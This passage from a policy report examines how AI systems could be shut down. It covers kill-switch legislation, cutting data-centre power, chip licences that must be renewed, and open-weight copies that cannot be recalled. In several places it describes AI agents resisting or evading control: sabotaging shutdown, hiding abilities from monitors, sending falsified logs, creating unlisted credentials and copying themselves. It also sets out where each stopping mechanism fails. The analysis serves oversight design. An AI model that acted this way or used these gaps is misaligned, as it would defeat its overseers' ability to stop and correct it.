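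The bill covers a company only if it operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, sells access to it, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The purchasing agent's manufacturer doesn't meet the last two conditions. If the government ordered the manufacturer's model provider to stop, the provider would have to notify the manufacturer "to the extent practicable", but nobody would have to cancel the nightly invoice job.

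The bill is stronger on verification. A company that receives a shutdown order must preserve the weights and telemetry (the system's automatic records of its activity) and confirm that it has carried out the order. The government must then check by audit, telemetry, inspection or other forensic review. One clause weakens this by exempting technical defects that the company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. A company that found its stop broken once a year and took the full 30 days to fix it would lack a working stop for 8% of the year, and could keep its models running throughout.

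South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires human management and supervision of high-impact AI, and lets the science ministry order a company to end a violation. Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026. After a serious incident, it requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or withdraw the system, and lets the authorities demand a suspension. Neither law specifies what state a suspended system must be in, so an operator could reasonably argue that a category 2 hold was enough.

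Two more US bills followed in September 2026, according to McEachran. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for controlling AI agents, and the AI Emergency Button Act also aims to keep humans in control. In October, McEachran described all three bills as proposals. Any that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse. In California, Newsom signed an executive order calling for an expert panel to develop new AI safety measures (Chen, 2026, *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models*). The panel's advice may later lead to a definition, but the order is a much smaller step than the bill he vetoed.

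### Who should be able to order a stop

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the head of national intelligence. Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. In the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argues that no law guarantees that AI companies can shut down a system that gets out of control. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network expects the bill to help the industry, because "brakes are the reason cars go fast". The same release cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, though that result doesn't settle who should control it.

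The June order against Anthropic gave both sides evidence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* concludes that the government, not the companies, will now decide when a model is too dangerous, and warns that without legislation, officials will have to rely on "ad hoc legal contortions" such as export controls. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the order's legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. On this view, a dedicated law would at least set out the grounds for an order and a way to challenge it.

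The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* takes the opposite lesson from the same event. All software has flaws that need fixing, it argues, and the question is whether the government may now shut down an AI company "every time a vulnerability surfaces, regardless of who makes the claim". Its objection applies more to the June order than to the bill. Under the bill, the Secretary may act only after a covered incident has occurred, meaning one of the following, outside structured testing:

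- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down;
- unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage;
- concealment by the AI of its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring or shutdown mechanisms;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

These limits would make it hard to use the power in either of the cases that led to the bill. Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the Fable 5 affair and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. But the researchers who got around Fable 5's safeguards had prompted the model to find software flaws, and a model that does what its user asks is not obviously out of control or sabotaging anything. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test, and the bill excludes structured testing. A court might decide that the exclusion ended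 when the agents left the test environment, but that question might not be settled before the power was needed in an emergency.

A company could petition against an order within 48 hours, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. The order would stay in force in the meantime, and if the Secretary didn't answer, the petition would be denied. A mistaken order could therefore last a week before the company received an answer, though the company could also go to a federal appeals court. The fine for disobeying would be up to $20 million a day. The smallest company the bill covers earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI, so it could hardly afford to disobey. A company earning $50 billion a year, or $137 million a day, might prefer to pay the fine while it contested the order.

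The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a scenario in which an AI changes the passwords on its own servers and then attacks air traffic control. A switch that needed those passwords would fail, which is a reason to build the switch as a separate channel. However, a switch that can halt services across a country is also an attractive target, so it needs correspondingly strong protection.

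In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Lisa Klaassen (2026) call it "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use is justified. The AI Kill Switch Act specifies, at least on paper, who would trigger it and when its use is justified, but leaves open what it would shut off because it never defines "shut down".

Members of the UK Parliament proposed a similar power in *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Their explanatory statement describes "last-resort powers" for an emergency caused by AI in a data centre. According to A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*, the amendment would allow regulations under which a minister could direct the shutdown of data centres or of the AI systems in them. Hale (2026) reports in *You're still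 going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the government had rejected calls for a kill switch by 14 September 2026. The quotation in that title continues "created in the US", which points to a difficulty for any national switch. A British minister could close a data centre in Britain, but the same model might continue to serve British users from another country.

A shutdown could also be automatic, with no company employee or official giving the order. According to Axios, OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". This would be the fastest arrangement, and it would avoid hesitation for commercial reasons. But the company would still choose what counts as severe. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds in the industry for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency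 response.

It seems best to divide the power to stop a system according to how many deployments the stop affects. An operator should be able to stop its own deployment without asking anyone, because it bears most of the consequences of a mistake. An order to withdraw a model from everyone affects thousands of deployments whose operators have done nothing wrong, so it needs published grounds, a named official and a quick appeal.

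### Cutting the electricity

Colgan and colleagues at Brown University argue that current proposals focus on who decides to stop an AI system and neglect how to carry out the decision. They examined the method that sounds simplest, cutting the power, and concluded that no US official could do it both quickly and legally.

They rank cutting the power last of six responses, after monitoring the system, disconnecting it from the network or revoking its credentials, shutting down the model, closing the data centre, and forcing network companies to cut it off. It comes last because it is the least precise and most costly. It is worth considering when the others have failed, the hardware is in a known place, and the agent can't quickly move elsewhere.

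Colgan and colleagues give the example of a mid-sized firm that licenses a model, adapts it for commercial hacking work, and runs it as an agent on rented capacity in a shared data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It also sends the firm falsified logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The model's developer can't help, because the licence gives it no control over the adapted copy. Nobody can revoke all the agent's credentials, because it has created new ones that nobody has listed.

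Even here, cutting the power may fail. Colgan and colleagues identify five failure modes, including difficulty locating the agent's hardware, on-site backup power, and uncertainty about which laws and institutions would apply. If the companies involved won't act voluntarily, a shutdown would realistically have to go through the courts, which takes time. The method fails if the agent can copy itself to new machines faster than people can find it and issue an order.

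Backup power is the best documented of these obstacles. PJM, which operates the electricity grid in much of the eastern United States, has recorded three events since 2024 in which data centres in Virginia suddenly stopped drawing power from the grid. The first two, in July 2024 and February 2025, each removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand. The third, on 22 July 2026, was the largest in PJM's history. A mechanical failure took one power line out of service, and data centres drawing about 3,800 megawatts switched themselves to backup generators.

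Those disconnections happened automatically when the data centres' equipment detected a disturbance and switched to backup power, as its owners intended. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, confirmed this with the owners for its *Incident Review* of the 2024 event. According to Power Magazine, some of the equipment counts disturbances and typically switches after three within a minute. The building then stays on backup power until someone reconnects it by hand, so some of the load stayed off the grid for hours.

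A sudden disconnection also affects other users of the grid. In July 2026, the first group of data centres to disconnect had been drawing nearly 3,000 megawatts, and losing that load raised the voltage so much that a second group disconnected too. PJM corrected the imbalance within nine minutes and reported no significant effect on reliability. But an official who cut off several large data centres at once could cause unrelated ones to switch to their generators, and would need the grid operator's help to keep the rest of the system stable.

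Existing emergency powers over electricity don't necessarily turn anything off. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) describes an October 2026 order that allowed large customers to be moved onto backup power. This protects households from a shortage while the customers' computers keep running.

Suppose one of the purchasing agent's regions has enough generator fuel for 48 hours. If the authorities only cut the grid supply, the agent could pay out about $5.2 million before the fuel ran out, and more if a lorry delivered diesel. Stopping the region sooner means shutting down the generators, which normally requires the data centre's operator, but the authorities may have cut the power because that operator refused to act or was absent.

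Some future data centres won't have a grid connection. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) cites reports that Amazon is developing a 7.6-gigawatt gas-powered site in West Texas and that Microsoft is developing a 2-gigawatt site nearby with Chevron. To cut power to these sites, the authorities would have to order the owner to stop the generators or cut off the gas.

### Chips that need permission to run

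A chip can also be built to stop unless someone regularly authorises it to continue, as James Petrie proposes in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025). This is a keep-alive arrangement like the purchasing agent's network gate, but inside the hardware.

Each AI chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. A block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to the licence issuer. The issuer returns a licence with a digital signature that only its secret key can produce. The block checks the signature with a matching public key and lets the chip work until the licence expires. The next licence has to match a new random number, so the owner can't reuse an old licence.

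The large number of blocks makes tampering slow. Suppose a chip has 5,000 blocks, each controlling its own part of the circuit, and a skilled attacker needs an hour to disable one. Disabling them all would take 5,000 hours, or about seven months of continuous work, and a large model may need many chips.

Petrie's blocks use standard circuit components, so existing factories could make them. But the proposal is for the next generation of AI chips. Nobody can add the blocks to chips that data centres already own, which could run for years more.

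The length of the licence determines how quickly the stop takes effect and how long the chip can keep working when problems at the issuer prevent renewal. If the issuer decides to stop the purchasing agent just after renewing the licence, and every other control has failed, the agent can keep running until the licence expires.

| Licence lasts | Renewed every | Longest wait for the stop | Payments during that wait | Shortest issuer outage that could halt a healthy chip |
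|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | Day | 7 days | $18.1 million | 6 days |
| 1 day | Hour | 24 hours | $2.6 million | 23 hours |
| 1 hour | 10 minutes | 60 minutes | $108,000 | 50 minutes |

If the wait were shortened to the 60 seconds of a category 0 stop, an outage of less than a minute could halt every chip that depended on the issuer. Chip licences are therefore better suited to stopping stolen hardware, or hardware whose owner refuses to cooperate, than to an emergency in which money is being lost every minute.

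An accident at the issuer could be very disruptive. In December 2018, an expired digital certificate in Ericsson's software cut off mobile data for millions of customers of the British network O2, though nobody had decided to stop the network. If most AI chips depended on one issuer, a similar mistake could halt triage assistants and purchasing agents at the same time.

The issuer could also abuse its power, for example by refusing licences to a competitor or to another country's hospitals. One safeguard is to divide the power to sign among several organisations. If three out of five must sign, a thief needs three keys to authorise a chip, and a chip stops only if three organisations refuse. Requiring only two signatures would make a wrongful shutdown harder, since four organisations would have to refuse, but a thief would need only two keys.

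Even a perfect licence system would stop only part of a deployment. The purchasing agent's scaffold, queue and schedules can run on ordinary processors without AI chips, and its workers could send their requests to a model elsewhere. Because the licence applies to the chip rather than to a particular model, withholding it would also stop every other job on the same hardware. If the issuer's software later renewed the licence automatically, the replicas could restart without anyone deciding to restart them, which would violate condition 5.

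### Copies that nobody can recall

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. They can later remove the files from their websites, but not from other people's disks. If 100,000 people have downloaded a model and 99.9% of them delete it on request, 100 copies remain, and each can be copied again.

These copies are difficult to monitor. RAND notes that people can use and modify open models with little oversight. Colgan and colleagues write that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the places that could run a dangerous copy are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it.

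Vermeer, the RAND researcher who called a local cutoff probably trivial to build, has also examined three responses to a rogue AI spread across the world. The first is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which would damage electronics over a wide area. The second is a shutdown of the global internet, and the third is specialised AI tools built to fight the rogue system. The first two are hardly ways to reach a safe state, because they would also damage or disconnect hospitals, banks and water supplies.

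Most operators don't face this problem, because stopping a deployment is different from ending a model's availability. The table separates the actions that people often call turning off an AI.

| Action | What ends | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| An operator stops its deployment | One service, such as the purchasing agent | The model, for everyone else |
| A provider withdraws a model | Answers from that provider | Customers' scaffolds, and copies on other companies' servers |
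| A developer stops publishing the weights | Downloads from that developer | Every copy already downloaded, and new copies made from those |
| Every holder deletes the weights | The model's availability | Other models, and the scaffolds that can call them |

The EU AI Act makes a related distinction between withdrawal, which prevents an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall, which aims to get systems already with deployers returned, taken out of service or disabled. A recall can work when the authorities know who has the system, but few records exist of who holds downloaded weights.

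If the purchasing agent used a model with open weights, its operator could still turn the agent off completely, even though the model would remain available worldwide. A student running the same weights on a laptop has no access to the agent's credentials, queue or memory, so the laptop isn't part of the deployment and condition 4 doesn't cover it.

This changes if a copy has something that belongs to the agent. If an employee had taken home the weights, the session logs and a payment credential, the laptop could continue the agent's unfinished orders. It would then be a replica, and the agent would not be off while the laptop was running. The manufacturer might never find the laptop, but the measures that keep the forgotten test copy from paying anyone would work on it too. Banks, mail providers and other services can shut out copies they don't know about because they control which requests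 they accept.
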